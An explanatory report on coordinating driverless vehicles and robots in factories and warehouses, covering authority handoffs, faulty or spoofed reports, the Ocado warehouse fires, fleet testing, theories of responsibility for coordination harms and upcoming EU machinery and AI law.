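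Engineers call the second approach damping, and it is slower to even out unequal queues. If drill A starts with 30 parts and drill B with 10, perhaps after a breakdown, sending everything to drill B evens out the queues within one hour, while the 60 per cent rule takes five. Fresher information is a better remedy where it is available. If the drills published their queue lengths every six minutes, only two parts would act on the same figures, and the swing would shrink to about two parts.

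The Bremen researchers used differential equations to calculate the settings at which a factory stays stable, roughly meaning that quantities such as queues stay within bounds, and then refined the results by simulation. Drills whose queues swing forever between 2 and 18 parts would count as stable, so a company that wants reliable delivery times also has to measure the swings.

Making objects stick to their choices can also stabilise a system, because they can't all switch back at once. In the Bremen freight simulation, trucks performed worse when they replanned at every stop, and giving more weight to packages waiting at the truck's current stop recovered only part of the loss.

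Lin and colleagues measured how long commitment should last at a crossing. Throughput was highest when the planned sequence of vehicles lapsed after 5 seconds in undisturbed traffic and after 10 seconds under heavy disturbance, with gains of 6 and 12 per cent respectively over a sequence that lapsed at once. A shorter limit discards sequences that are still good, and a longer one leaves vehicles stuck behind a late vehicle. In a factory the right period would be much longer. A simple rule for the pump housings would let them leave machine 2's queue only if another machine would finish them at least an hour sooner.

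### When the central computer and the vehicle disagree

Some deadlocks result from bad information. Every controller and vehicle has a world model, its current data about its surroundings, and two world models can contradict each other. Markaj and colleagues examine this with two vehicles and a transfer point, a partly automated station where vehicles deliver or collect loads. The station last reported that it was ready, so the central control system sends both vehicles there. But the station's mechanism is still moving, which its interface doesn't report. A nearby vehicle could detect the movement with its own sensors.

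Markaj and colleagues argue that rules for sharing resources don't explain this kind of failure, which arises because nobody has settled whose information counts. Their framework gives authority to the party with the better information. Which party that is depends on whether the central data about a piece of equipment are recent and consistent, and on how well the central system can observe that equipment. Together, these two factors define four zones of authority. More automated equipment usually reports more, but a sophisticated machine from another manufacturer may report very little.

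| Central data | Equipment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Easy to observe | The central system, and the vehicle follows its instructions |
| Good | Hard to observe | The vehicle, during its final approach, after which it reports back |
| Poor | Easy to observe | The vehicle, from its own sensors, but it must flag the situation for escalation |
| Poor | Hard to observe | Neither, so the vehicle halts, escalates and waits for clearance |

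Markaj and colleagues list six triggers for a handoff, the transfer of authority from one party to the other. Four pass it from the central system to the vehicle:

- The vehicle comes within a set distance of the equipment.
- The vehicle's sensor readings differ from the central data by more than a set amount.
- The equipment is manual or only partly automated.
- The central data are older than a set limit.

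The other two return authority to the central system, either because the vehicle has finished with the equipment or because it has detected a deadlock. The receiving side must acknowledge every transfer.

They also sort deadlocks by who had authority at the time. In type A, nobody had it, and both parties acted on their own data. The remedy is to halt and escalate before either commits. In type B, authority was being transferred, for example because the central system had handed it over but the vehicle had not yet accepted it. The acknowledgement is meant to close this gap. In type C, authority was in place, but the parties acted on contradictory data. The remedy is to reconcile the data, with the vehicle's sensors taking precedence close to the equipment.

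The researchers simulated the station twice. With fixed authority, both vehicles relied on the outdated report. The second committed itself after 12 seconds, while the station still couldn't serve it, and neither vehicle finished its transfer, resulting in a type C deadlock. In the other run, the first vehicle came within the set distance after 7 seconds and took over authority. Its sensors showed that the station wasn't ready, so the central system corrected its data and held back the second vehicle, and both transfers succeeded. Repeating the test with VDA 5050 messages gave the same result, so the idea may work with existing interfaces.

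Markaj and colleagues admit that this evidence is thin. They tested one scenario, with two vehicles and one station, and set the thresholds by hand. They regard finding the right thresholds as the main open problem. If the set distance had been so short that the handoff came after 12 seconds, the handoff would have been too late. If the age limit were shorter than the normal interval between reports, authority would pass to the vehicles all the time.

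They also assume that the mediator, the program that compares the data and assigns authority, always works. Fixed authority was also a weak baseline in this case. A central system could have avoided the deadlock too by sending the second vehicle only after the first had reported success, though this would have meant some waiting.

The framework could still be useful for human oversight because it requires the system to show who is deciding at each moment. In its fourth zone, the vehicle requests clearance when the central data are poor and the equipment is hard to observe. An operator who relies on the control-room screen then has no better information than the software, so somebody has to look at the station, in person or through a camera, to give clearance responsibly.

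Markaj and colleagues intend the thresholds to change as vehicles improve, so that a company can give vehicles more authority without redesigning the system. An engineer could therefore move much of the control from the centre to the vehicles by editing three numbers. A company would be wise to treat such an edit as a change to the safety concept and record who made it.

### Faulty and false reports

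A wrong report can do more damage than the outdated one in the transfer-point example, because other objects act on it. Suppose the bit of one of three drills snaps, but the machine keeps running its program and reports each part finished after 2 minutes instead of 30. Its queue is now always the shortest, so the queue length estimator sends it nearly every part. The pheromone method does the same, because the broken drill has the best recorded times. If six parts arrive an hour and an inspector discovers the fault after four hours, the drill may have spoiled 24 parts, compared with eight under a fixed schedule that divided the work equally.

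An attacker could also mislead the objects by sending a false offer in machine 3's name. An offer of one hour could win the pump housings, although the true figure is 6.5. The standard defence is authentication, in which each machine signs its messages with a secret digital key and the recipients check the signature. A valid signature shows that the message came from machine 3 and that nobody has altered it. A time stamp or serial number also lets recipients reject an old message that an attacker sends again.

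However, a signature proves only where a message came from. The broken drill signs its reports correctly, and so does a machine whose controller an attacker has taken over. Recipients therefore also need plausibility checks, which compare a report with other evidence. A vehicle can't travel 200 metres in two seconds, and if a drill reports finishing a job in 2 minutes that has always taken 30, someone should inspect it.

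Such checks limit the size of false claims but don't prevent them. Suppose parts at machine 3 recently took six hours on average, and the housings' agent rejects any offer more than 50 per cent below that. It would reject a false offer of one hour but accept a false offer of three and a half, which beats machine 2's accurate offer of six. The check can also reject correct offers. If workers have just cleared machine 3's queue, the machine might correctly offer one hour, and the agent would still reject it.

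Comparing promises with results would eventually expose a machine that repeatedly gives false information. But each order uses a machine only briefly, so the agents would have to share their results, and the first few orders would still be affected.

When the central data and a vehicle's sensors disagree near the equipment, Markaj and colleagues give precedence to the sensors. This is sensible if the central data are old, but it also lets a dirty or compromised sensor override the central data where a mistake has physical consequences. A second sensor at the station would help.

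A compromised vehicle can also block others without touching them, by repeatedly reserving a crossing. A time limit on reservations contains this, but the system shouldn't release the floor just because time runs out, since a broken-down vehicle may still be there. OpenRing handles late reports better. They can make vehicles wait, but they can't close a ring because they don't change the coordinator's count of occupied places. However, its proof assumes that vehicles drive only where the coordinator has given permission, so the guarantee doesn't cover a vehicle that ignores the coordinator.

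### The fires at Erith and Andover

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's automated warehouse in Erith, south-east London. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes it to a collision of three robots on top of the storage grid. *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (Bateman, 2021) reported that the fire brigade sent 15 engines and about 100 firefighters. About 800 staff had left the building before the brigade arrived. Nobody was hurt, and the fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid, but customers lost orders.

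Ocado didn't explain in its statement why the robots collided. The day after the fire started, the London Fire Brigade still considered the cause unclear (Logistics Matters, *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC*, 2021). No official finding on the collision appears to be public. This may be because the brigade charges for its investigation reports and doesn't release them under freedom of information law, as it explained when refusing a request about a different fire (London Fire Brigade, 2022).

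If central software managed the traffic at Erith, as is usual on such grids, the fire shows that central coordination doesn't rule out collisions. A central program can plan routes that never conflict, but its data become wrong if a robot loses power, slips or fails to receive a message. No cause has been published, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault at Erith was in the software, a robot or the track. One fire can't show whether robots that settled right of way among themselves would have collided more or less often.

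An earlier fire is much better documented. In February 2019, Ocado lost its warehouse in Andover, where more than 500 robots worked on two grids. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), which draws on the company's own video recordings, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:41 | An electric arc starts a fire while a robot is charging |
| 2:15 | An engineer notices the fire, which the automatic detection system has missed |
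| 2:26 | The sprinklers come on |
| Later | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, then turn them back on and call the fire service |

About an hour passed between ignition and the call. The fire grew considerably while the sprinklers were off, which the authority considers a significant factor in the sprinklers' failure. Firefighters worked for four days, but the fire was deep inside a grid that they couldn't enter, and the building was a total loss. Euronews (2019) reported that a separate assessment by Ocado, its insurer and the fire service traced the fire to a fault in a charging unit, which set light to a robot's plastic lid.

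The Andover fire became a disaster because the automatic detection failed and people then overrode the sprinklers. The fire had nothing to do with how the robots coordinated. The case is a problem for the view that human intervention is the ultimate safeguard, because the staff could intervene but misjudged the fire. They needed a clear rule about when to call for help and who may switch off a safety system.

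Ocado Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2021* attributes the limited damage at Erith to measures the company took after Andover. This is the company's own account, and the fires differed in other ways, including how they started. But fire protection plausibly made more difference to the outcome than any change to the traffic software could have.

### Why safe vehicles don't make a safe fleet

Each vehicle's own scanner can trigger a protective stop, whatever the fleet's software does. ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers such functions and the preparation of the areas where the trucks drive.

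The scanner has to detect an obstacle from further away than the vehicle needs to stop:

Stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A vehicle that travels at 2 metres per second, reacts within a quarter of a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2.5 metres to stop. At half the speed, it needs only 0.75 metres. Lower speed limits are therefore effective where people walk. They still work when the fleet's software has wrong data, because stopping distance depends only on the vehicle's own speed, reaction time and brakes.

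A test of one vehicle may not cover what happens when two meet. Suppose a vehicle's scanner triggers the brakes 3 metres from an obstacle, and the vehicle needs 2.5 metres to stop. It passes a test with a stationary box, stopping half a metre short. If two such vehicles drive towards each other, both start braking when they are 3 metres apart, but together they need 5 metres to stop, so they collide. A fleet avoids such collisions only if the scanners detect obstacles from further away, the vehicles drive more slowly or the traffic rules keep them from meeting head-on.

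Rules can also conflict when vehicles come from different manufacturers. One vehicle may give way to traffic from the right, and another to whichever vehicle arrived first. Either rule may work well in a fleet where every vehicle follows it. If the two vehicles meet at a crossing, each may wait for the other, or both may enter and be stopped nose to nose by their scanners. Approving each vehicle separately does not cover either case.

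Preventing every collision wouldn't prevent blockages. Lin and colleagues tested five control methods in 98 runs of a physics simulation, and the vehicles always stayed at least 16 centimetres apart. Yet the simplest method, first come, first served, deadlocked in 13 of its 21 runs. The four vehicles at the crossing would also pass every scanner test. Protective stops can even contribute to blockages by making vehicles late, which upsets the planned order.

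Some programs avoid collisions by changing a robot's intended movement just enough to keep it clear of others. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that these programs can cause deadlock. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) combines collision avoidance with preferences for which robot yields, and derives conditions under which the robots can't deadlock. The method also handled robot failures in simulation. It is promising because it treats collisions and blockages together, but it hasn't yet been tested in a warehouse.

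A company therefore has to test the vehicles together before it approves a fleet, in the actual layout and with late vehicles, lost connections and wrong reports. It has to repeat the tests when it adds another manufacturer's vehicles or changes a right-of-way rule, even if each vehicle's own approval is still valid.

A scanner can't detect that a small customer's pump housings keep waiting behind rush orders, so bad allocations need a different kind of check, such as a limit on how long any order may wait.

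## Who is responsible when the harm comes from coordination?

When vehicles injure someone because their rules are incompatible, the people who built, combined and ran them are responsible, though each is usually responsible for only a small part. Nobody chose the outcome, and perhaps nobody knew enough to predict it. Philosophers disagree about whether this leaves a gap in responsibility. In a factory, companies can close most of any gap by deciding beforehand who has to check what.

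### Two vehicles at a crossing

Suppose a logistics firm operates driverless vehicles from makers A and B in a client's factory. An integrator, a company that connects equipment from different suppliers, has linked the vehicles by radio so that they can settle right of way among themselves.

All the vehicles reserve a crossing before they enter it, but the two makers treat silence differently. A vehicle from maker A sends a request and drives on if no objection arrives within one second. This is safe among A's vehicles because any that holds a reservation always objects. A vehicle from maker B moves only after it receives explicit consent, so among B's vehicles, one that holds a reservation can safely leave later requests unanswered.

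One afternoon, a B vehicle carrying crates of pump housings has reserved a crossing. An A vehicle comes into radio range, requests the same crossing, gets no reply and enters after one second. Both scanners work, and the vehicles brake hard and avoid a collision, but the top crate slides off the B vehicle and breaks the foot of a worker on the walkway beside the crossing.

Both vehicles followed their rules. The same misunderstanding had already caused four emergency stops at this crossing in two weeks, all without injury. The operator cleared each with one click, as the operating company's instructions required.

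| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Maker A | Its vehicles treat silence as consent | Require explicit consent |
| Maker B | Its vehicles don't answer requests they refuse | Send a refusal every time |
| Integrator | Nobody had tested the two kinds of vehicle together | Compare the rules and test mixed traffic |
| Operating company | The fleet was mixed, and its log contained four emergency stops | Keep the makers' vehicles apart, or investigate the stops |
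| Operator | There had been four stops, but not why | Block the crossing |
| Client | People walked there, and nobody strapped the crates | Move the walkway, or strap the crates |

Reid and colleagues call this kind of mismatch semantic divergence, meaning that two agents interpret the same vocabulary differently. They recommend that organisations agree on what important terms mean before their agents interact. Here, the organisations had not agreed on what the absence of a message meant.

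### Could anyone have predicted it?

The philosophical debate about machines that nobody fully controls goes back largely to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives.

An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Matthias gives the example of a candle. If a man burns down his house while using one properly, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user could not have expected it to explode.

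Machines that learn during operation upset this division. Matthias imagines a group of lifts in an office tower that adjusts to traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

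The crossing fits this argument only partly. Both vehicles followed written rules rather than learned behaviour, and an engineer who read the two sets of rules together could have found the conflict, so the injury was predictable in principle, although nobody predicted it. If the vehicles had learned by trial and error when to give way, as the simulated robots in Müller's deadlock study did, there would have been no written rules to compare, and the case would be much closer to that of the lifts.

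Matthias's point about manuals does apply, however. Makers A and B each have a manual that correctly describes their own vehicles. The operating company received control of each kind of vehicle in the way Matthias describes, but nobody had written a manual for using the two kinds together.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. A strong reason to doubt the gap is that people choose to deploy these machines. The operating company chose vehicles that negotiate, bought them from two makers and put them near a walkway, even though it didn't choose the injury. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without advertising their dangers, but he treats this as a separate matter.

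He also answers the argument from choice, saying that modern societies can't do without such machines because simpler ones can't handle the tasks. That may be true of planetary exploration, one of his examples, but it is much less convincing for a factory. An operating company that lets its vehicles negotiate could have used a central controller instead, so it should be able to justify its choice.

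Baum and colleagues describe the resulting duty as strict moral answerability. Whoever sets an AI agent to work must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On this view, even if the operating company had tested everything it reasonably could, it would owe the injured worker an explanation of why it used these vehicles and what it did to make them safe.

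This reply doesn't refute Matthias, because he worries about the injustice of blaming people for things they couldn't control, and a duty to explain isn't the same as blame. The worker might reasonably want more than an explanation. But together the two positions give a workable order for questions about the crossing. The operating company has to answer first, and its answers, along with those of the other five, show whether anyone also deserves blame.

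### Six small contributions

Each of the six can blame the other five. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson argued against two common solutions. At the crossing, hierarchical responsibility would mean blaming whoever is in charge of the operating company, and collective responsibility would mean blaming all six together. He wanted instead to judge each person by what they did.

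*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out two tests. The causal test is whether the harm would have happened without the person's act or omission. The volitional test is whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

All six pass the causal test. If maker B's vehicle had sent a refusal, maker A's would have waited. If the client had strapped the crates, the hard braking would have hurt nobody. The test shows that each contributed, but not who contributed most. To judge that, Thompson looks at what people in each position are expected to do. Checking that the two makers' rules are compatible is a central part of an integrator's job, so the integrator's failure to check counts for more than the client's loose crates.

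The volitional test is mostly about excuses, and Thompson accepts few of them:

- The operating company's manager may plead ignorance of how B's vehicles treat silence. Thompson wouldn't require the manager to have foreseen that detail. It is enough that the manager should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely, and four emergency stops in two weeks were a clear sign.
- The integrator may say that if it had insisted on a joint test, the operating company would have hired a competitor that didn't. Thompson rejects this excuse because the competitor could say the same about the next one, and in the end nobody would be responsible.
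- The operating company may say that it had no choice, because the client insisted on keeping its old vehicles from maker B. This limits its options but doesn't remove them. It could still have given each maker's vehicles their own part of the building.

These tests distribute responsibility better than one might expect, but Thompson concedes that in large organisations the harm can be out of all proportion to anything an individual did wrong. A missing line in a test plan, for example, is a small fault. If the crate had hit the worker's head, that fault and others like it might have caused a death, and even added together they wouldn't seem to account for it.

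Thompson's solution is to assign responsibility before the harm happens. An organisation should name people who have to monitor its structure and correct or report its defects. If they neglect this, it is clear whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the disaster. The overseers need to be independent and well informed, and Thompson admits that these requirements conflict. The integrator's engineer knows both interfaces but is under pressure to finish the job, while the client's safety officer is under less pressure but may never have seen a right-of-way message. Thompson also acknowledges the irony of adding overseers to solve a problem caused by too many people being involved.

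Investigators who want to avoid blaming anyone can make this harder. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately not judging individuals. One of its chairs feared that naming people would split the commission and destroy its credibility. An inquiry into the crossing would face a similar temptation, because the companies have to go on working together. It could report that "the interface was inadequate", which is true and would offend nobody, but the next integrator wouldn't learn from this that comparing the rules is the integrator's job.

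Baum and colleagues also tie responsibility to roles. In their scheme, rules are set beforehand and results are inspected afterwards. They distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each traceable to a different person or group. The crossing looks like a failure of specification, because nobody had defined what silence means, followed by a failure of inspection, because nobody investigated the stops. It wasn't a failure of compliance, because the vehicles followed their rules.

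The contract could make a named engineer at the integrator answerable for every right-of-way rule in the mixed fleet, and a named manager at the operating company answerable for explaining every emergency stop within a day. Under such a contract, the manager would either have investigated the first stop or clearly breached a duty. The clause is easy to add, but it works only if the manager has the time to investigate and the authority to halt traffic. Whether any of these people or companies would have to pay damages is a separate legal question.

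### Why the operator may get the blame

Without such roles, the easiest person to blame is the operator, whose clicks appear in the log four times. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed several high-profile accidents with complex automated systems and the media coverage that followed. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people attribute responsibility to someone who had only limited control over the system. As EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains in its notice of a session she led, a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

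The operator had practically no control at the moment of the accident. The A vehicle entered the crossing one second after its request, and no alarm came before the braking. Matthias discusses a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a signal delay of 20 minutes. If the vehicle fell into a hole during a sandstorm, Matthias wouldn't hold the technician responsible. The operator was in the same position, except that the delay came from human reaction time instead of the radio link.

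The operator had more control during the previous two weeks, when they could have blocked the crossing. The process controllers at Altenwerder did this when vehicles bunched up on the quay, but they were employed to solve such problems. This operator was instructed to clear stops, and the screen didn't show what caused them. It would be fair to expect the operator to tell a supervisor after the third or fourth stop, but unfair to treat the missing report as the main cause. Dismissing the operator would also leave both makers' rules unchanged.

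Elish's concept is therefore a warning against a common mistake, but it doesn't make every operator innocent. If the screen had shown that two vehicles had claimed the same crossing, and the operator had the authority to close it, clearing the fourth stop would have been a serious failure. An inquiry has to establish what the operator could see and was allowed to do before it assigns blame.

The person nearest to the accident might also be its victim. If the injured worker had one foot outside the walkway markings, the companies involved might agree that this was the cause, since it spares them all from blame.

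### Was the fleet under human control?

Meaningful human control is an attempt to describe what people must arrange to remain responsible for a machine they don't steer. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Baum and colleagues explain this with a counterfactual, that the system would behave differently if the reason were different. They also distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, from distal ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly in response to proximal reasons and still fail to respond to a distal one, such as its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

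The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) adds that this person must be able to act and must understand that others may hold them responsible.

A fleet that coordinates itself through negotiation could meet both conditions, because neither requires a person to choose individual outcomes. Tracking requires the fleet's behaviour to change when people's reasons change, and tracing requires someone to understand the fleet well enough to answer for it.

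This fleet met neither condition. On tracking, each vehicle responded well to the proximal reason to brake for an obstacle. The client's distal reason was to keep people on the walkway safe. If the client had opened the walkway only a month earlier and the vehicles had kept crossing there at the same speed and by the same rules, the fleet would not have been responding to that reason. It would have responded if, for example, the client's map of walkways had automatically lowered speeds nearby and required explicit consent at every crossing.

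One engineer understood A's vehicles and another understood B's, but nobody understood how the two groups interacted. Two people who each understand half of the system don't satisfy the tracing condition if the danger comes from how the halves interact. A single engineer who had read both sets of rules and could change or suspend them would have satisfied it, even without being able to predict which vehicles would meet on a particular afternoon. It is harder to say how much understanding is enough in a fleet of hundreds, whose behaviour over a week nobody can predict.

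Calvert tries to make the two conditions usable by engineers. He combines ideas from work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare into a diagram of everyone who can influence a system. The machine, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre. Designers, manufacturers, trainers and the immediate surroundings come next, followed by regulators, government and society. An engineer then follows the chain of control from each person to the machine, checks whether that person has the necessary knowledge and ability, and looks for missing links.

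Calvert also distinguishes two ways a system improves. People and learning machines near the centre learn from experience, while designers and trainers further out make deliberate changes, such as software updates. At the crossing, only the first happened. The operator learned from the four stops, but learned to clear them quickly. No report reached either maker, so neither changed its software.

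The diagram has one autonomous technology at the centre and treats other machines nearby as part of the surroundings. If a fleet has two makers, each maker's diagram would therefore put the other's vehicles in the surroundings. Both diagrams could be correct and complete, but neither would show a person in charge of the two sets of vehicles together. Calvert asks for interactions between subsystems to be included, so the solution is for the operating company or integrator to draw a single diagram with the whole fleet at its centre.

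Calvert derived the framework from existing literature and expert discussion, and didn't test it on a working system. He admits that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because someone has to define people's reasons and check that the machine responds to them. The framework is useful for finding who is missing from the chain, but much less useful for testing whether a fleet does what people would want.

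### A mathematical approach

Mohsen and Naumov (2026) treat responsibility as something to design into a system. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, they ask how to divide decisions among agents so that, whenever harm occurs, at least one agent could have prevented it.

One model of responsibility represents a decision process as a network of points. At each decision point, one agent chooses the next step, and some end points are harmful. A strategy specifies what an agent chooses at every point it controls. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way there, it had a strategy that would have avoided all harm, whatever the other agents did.

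At the crossing, each vehicle can enter or wait, and harm is possible only if both enter. Either vehicle could have prevented it by waiting, so both are responsible.

With three vehicles, it can happen that none of them is responsible for the harm. The following example is adapted from one by Mohsen and Naumov, in which three factories dump waste into lakes. Three vehicles each have to set down one load in bay A, B or C beside the walkway. Each bay has room for one load, and a second would stick out into the walkway, where someone could trip over it. Vehicle 1 can reach bays A and B, vehicle 2 can reach B and C, and vehicle 3 can reach A and C. They choose in that order.

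| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 | Result | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | Harm | Vehicle 3 |
| A | B | C | Safe | |
| A | C | A | Harm | Nobody |
| A | C | C | Harm | Nobody |
| B | B | A | Harm | Nobody |
| B | B | C | Harm | Nobody |
| B | C | A | Safe | |
| B | C | C | Harm | Vehicle 3 |

In the first row, vehicle 3 could have used bay C, so it is responsible. In the third row, it had no safe choice, because both bays it could reach were already full. Vehicle 2 could have chosen bay B, but vehicle 3 might then have gone to bay A anyway, so vehicle 2 couldn't guarantee safety, and neither could vehicle 1. Four of the six harmful outcomes therefore have no responsible agent, and Mohsen and Naumov call these the mechanism's responsibility gap.

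Putting vehicles 2 and 3 under one agent makes the mechanism gap-free. Whatever vehicle 1 does, that agent can fill the two remaining bays, so it is responsible whenever harm occurs. Putting vehicles 1 and 2 under one agent wouldn't help, because vehicle 3 could still spoil any arrangement they make. Whether a gap remains therefore depends on which decisions a company combines, as well as how many.

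A mechanism has peer k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. The three-load example can't reach two-oversight, however the company divides the vehicles, but a larger example can. Suppose there are six loads, each bay has room for three, and loads 4, 5 and 6 have the same choices as loads 1, 2 and 3. One agent places the first three loads and another places the last three. The first agent can put one of its loads in each bay. Only two of the last three loads can reach any given bay, so no bay gets more than three. The second agent can do the same with its own loads, whatever the first has done. If a load ends up in the walkway, both agents could therefore have prevented it.

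Mohsen and Naumov prove that if k-oversight is possible at all in a given process, k agents are enough to provide it. They also give an efficient procedure for dividing the decisions among those agents. It works backwards from the harmful outcomes and gives each decision point a rank, which is roughly the number of avoidable mistakes that separate it from harm. If every starting point has a rank of at least k, the procedure assigns each of k agents the decisions at one rank. Each agent can then prevent harm on its own by never making the mistake at its rank.

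One suggested protection against a single rogue agent is to have two agents check each other. This works best if the agents fail independently. Two agents with the same software could make the same mistake, and both would then be formally responsible even though neither had corrected the other.

The definition also covers only agents that act one after another and implicitly know what has already happened. If the three vehicles chose their bays at the same moment, without knowing one another's choices, none of them would ever be responsible under it. It is based on what an agent could have done, whether or not the agent had any reason to do it. Maker A's vehicle is formally responsible because it could have waited, even though its data showed that the crossing was free.

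Under another definition, responsibility for seeing to harm, the responsible agent is the one that removes the last chance of a safe outcome, which is vehicle 2 in the third row of the table. This definition matches a common intuition about blame, but only one agent can remove the last chance, so this kind of responsibility can never give two-oversight in a process where agents act in turn.

A responsible agent in this sense may be software, which can't explain itself to the injured worker, pay compensation or feel blame. To make a person answerable, a company has to connect each agent to someone who understood its strategy and could have changed it. If the same operating company owns both agents in the six-load example, the two agents responsible for every harm belong to a single responsible company. A client that wants independent checks should therefore count the companies or people behind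 the agents.

### Reconstructing the accident

All these judgements depend on knowing what happened, and at the crossing the evidence is in at least four places.

| Record | What it would settle | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Whether the request arrived and whether the B vehicle answered | Both vehicles |
| World models | Whether each vehicle's data showed the crossing as free or reserved | Each vehicle |
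| Rule versions | Whether the one-second limit was in force that day | The makers |
| Clock times | Whether the reservation came before the request | Every device |
| Human commands | Who cleared the earlier stops and who last changed a setting | The operating company and the integrator |

Small differences between clocks can reverse the result. Suppose A's vehicle logged its request at 14:05:02.0 and B's vehicle logged its reservation at 14:05:02.8. B's vehicle then appears to have reserved the crossing while another request was pending, which would be B's error. But if B's clock was 1.5 seconds fast, the reservation really happened at 14:05:01.3, before the request. An investigator could discover this if B's vehicle had also logged the arrival of the request, at 14:05:03.5. A radio message takes only a fraction of a second, so most of the 1.5-second gap between sending and arrival must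 come from the clocks. This evidence won't exist if B's software doesn't store requests it leaves unanswered.

Rule versions are just as easy to lose. If maker A raises the limit from one second to three a week after the accident, tests on its updated vehicles won't reproduce what happened. Each log entry should therefore include the version of the rules in use at the time.

Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for cases where investigators can't join the records of different organisations. They recommend a shared system of identities, so that every action can be traced to a known organisation, and a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. They also recommend that each organisation sign the records of its own agents, so that maker B couldn't later produce a different account. These measures are meant for software agents but would also suit vehicles from several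 makers.

The companies need to agree on this before they connect the vehicles. After an injury, each holds evidence that could be used against it and has little reason to volunteer it. The evidence may also disappear within minutes, because the operating company will want to clear the crossing, and restarting a vehicle can erase its world model. The instructions for the night shift should therefore require staff to help the injured person first, then save the data from both vehicles before restarting them.

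## What does the law require of manufacturers and operating companies?

European law requires manufacturers to build safe vehicles and employers to use them safely. It is weaker when vehicles are individually safe but unsafe together, because most duties apply to a single machine, its maker and its supervisor. American and Japanese law have similar weaknesses in other areas.

As of October 2026, all the main European rules are about to change. In July, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed parts of the AI Act and moved most rules for AI in machinery out of that Act.

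| Date | What changes in the EU |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for member states to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law |
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk systems in fields such as employment |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk AI in certain other products, and equivalent requirements for machinery must apply by then |

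The accident at the crossing is a useful test of these rules. Maker A's vehicle treated the lack of a response from maker B's vehicle as consent, and a falling crate broke a worker's foot.

### The vehicle and its supervisor

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive under which mobile machines were expected to have a driver. It adds a category, autonomous mobile machinery, for machines that can ensure essential safety functions without constant operator involvement. Such a machine must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the manufacturer's risk assessment calls for it.

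"Where relevant", the machine also needs a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely. The function must give this supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where, and warn of dangerous situations that need intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, because the definition refers to "non permanent surveillance".

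The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor therefore needs a separate channel to forbid a zone or change a price, which are two of the most useful ways to steer a self-coordinating fleet. The vehicle must also perform its safety functions by itself whatever the supervisor orders, so a remote command can't override the scanner.

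The function must allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices work. Read literally, this applies to stopping too, so a supervisor whose camera had failed could not use the function to stop a vehicle, which can hardly be the intention. Official guidance could settle the point, but the European Commission has so far published only draft chapters of its guide, according to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy.

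These requirements concern one supervisor and one machine. The Machinery Regulation does not limit how many vehicles a person may supervise, although manufacturers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". An operator could have a complete and accurate view of each of 21 stuck vehicles and still not see which one is blocking the rest.

Where machines are designed to work together, a stop control must also be able to stop related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. This rule concerns danger to people, so it does not require anyone to end the negotiation in an orderly way if the remaining bookings merely cause confusion.

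### Software that learns

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines and declare them compliant. An outside body must do the assessment if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer must also keep the machine within its defined task and area, prevent it from learning or changing rules in ways that could create a hazard, and make sure people can correct it at any time.

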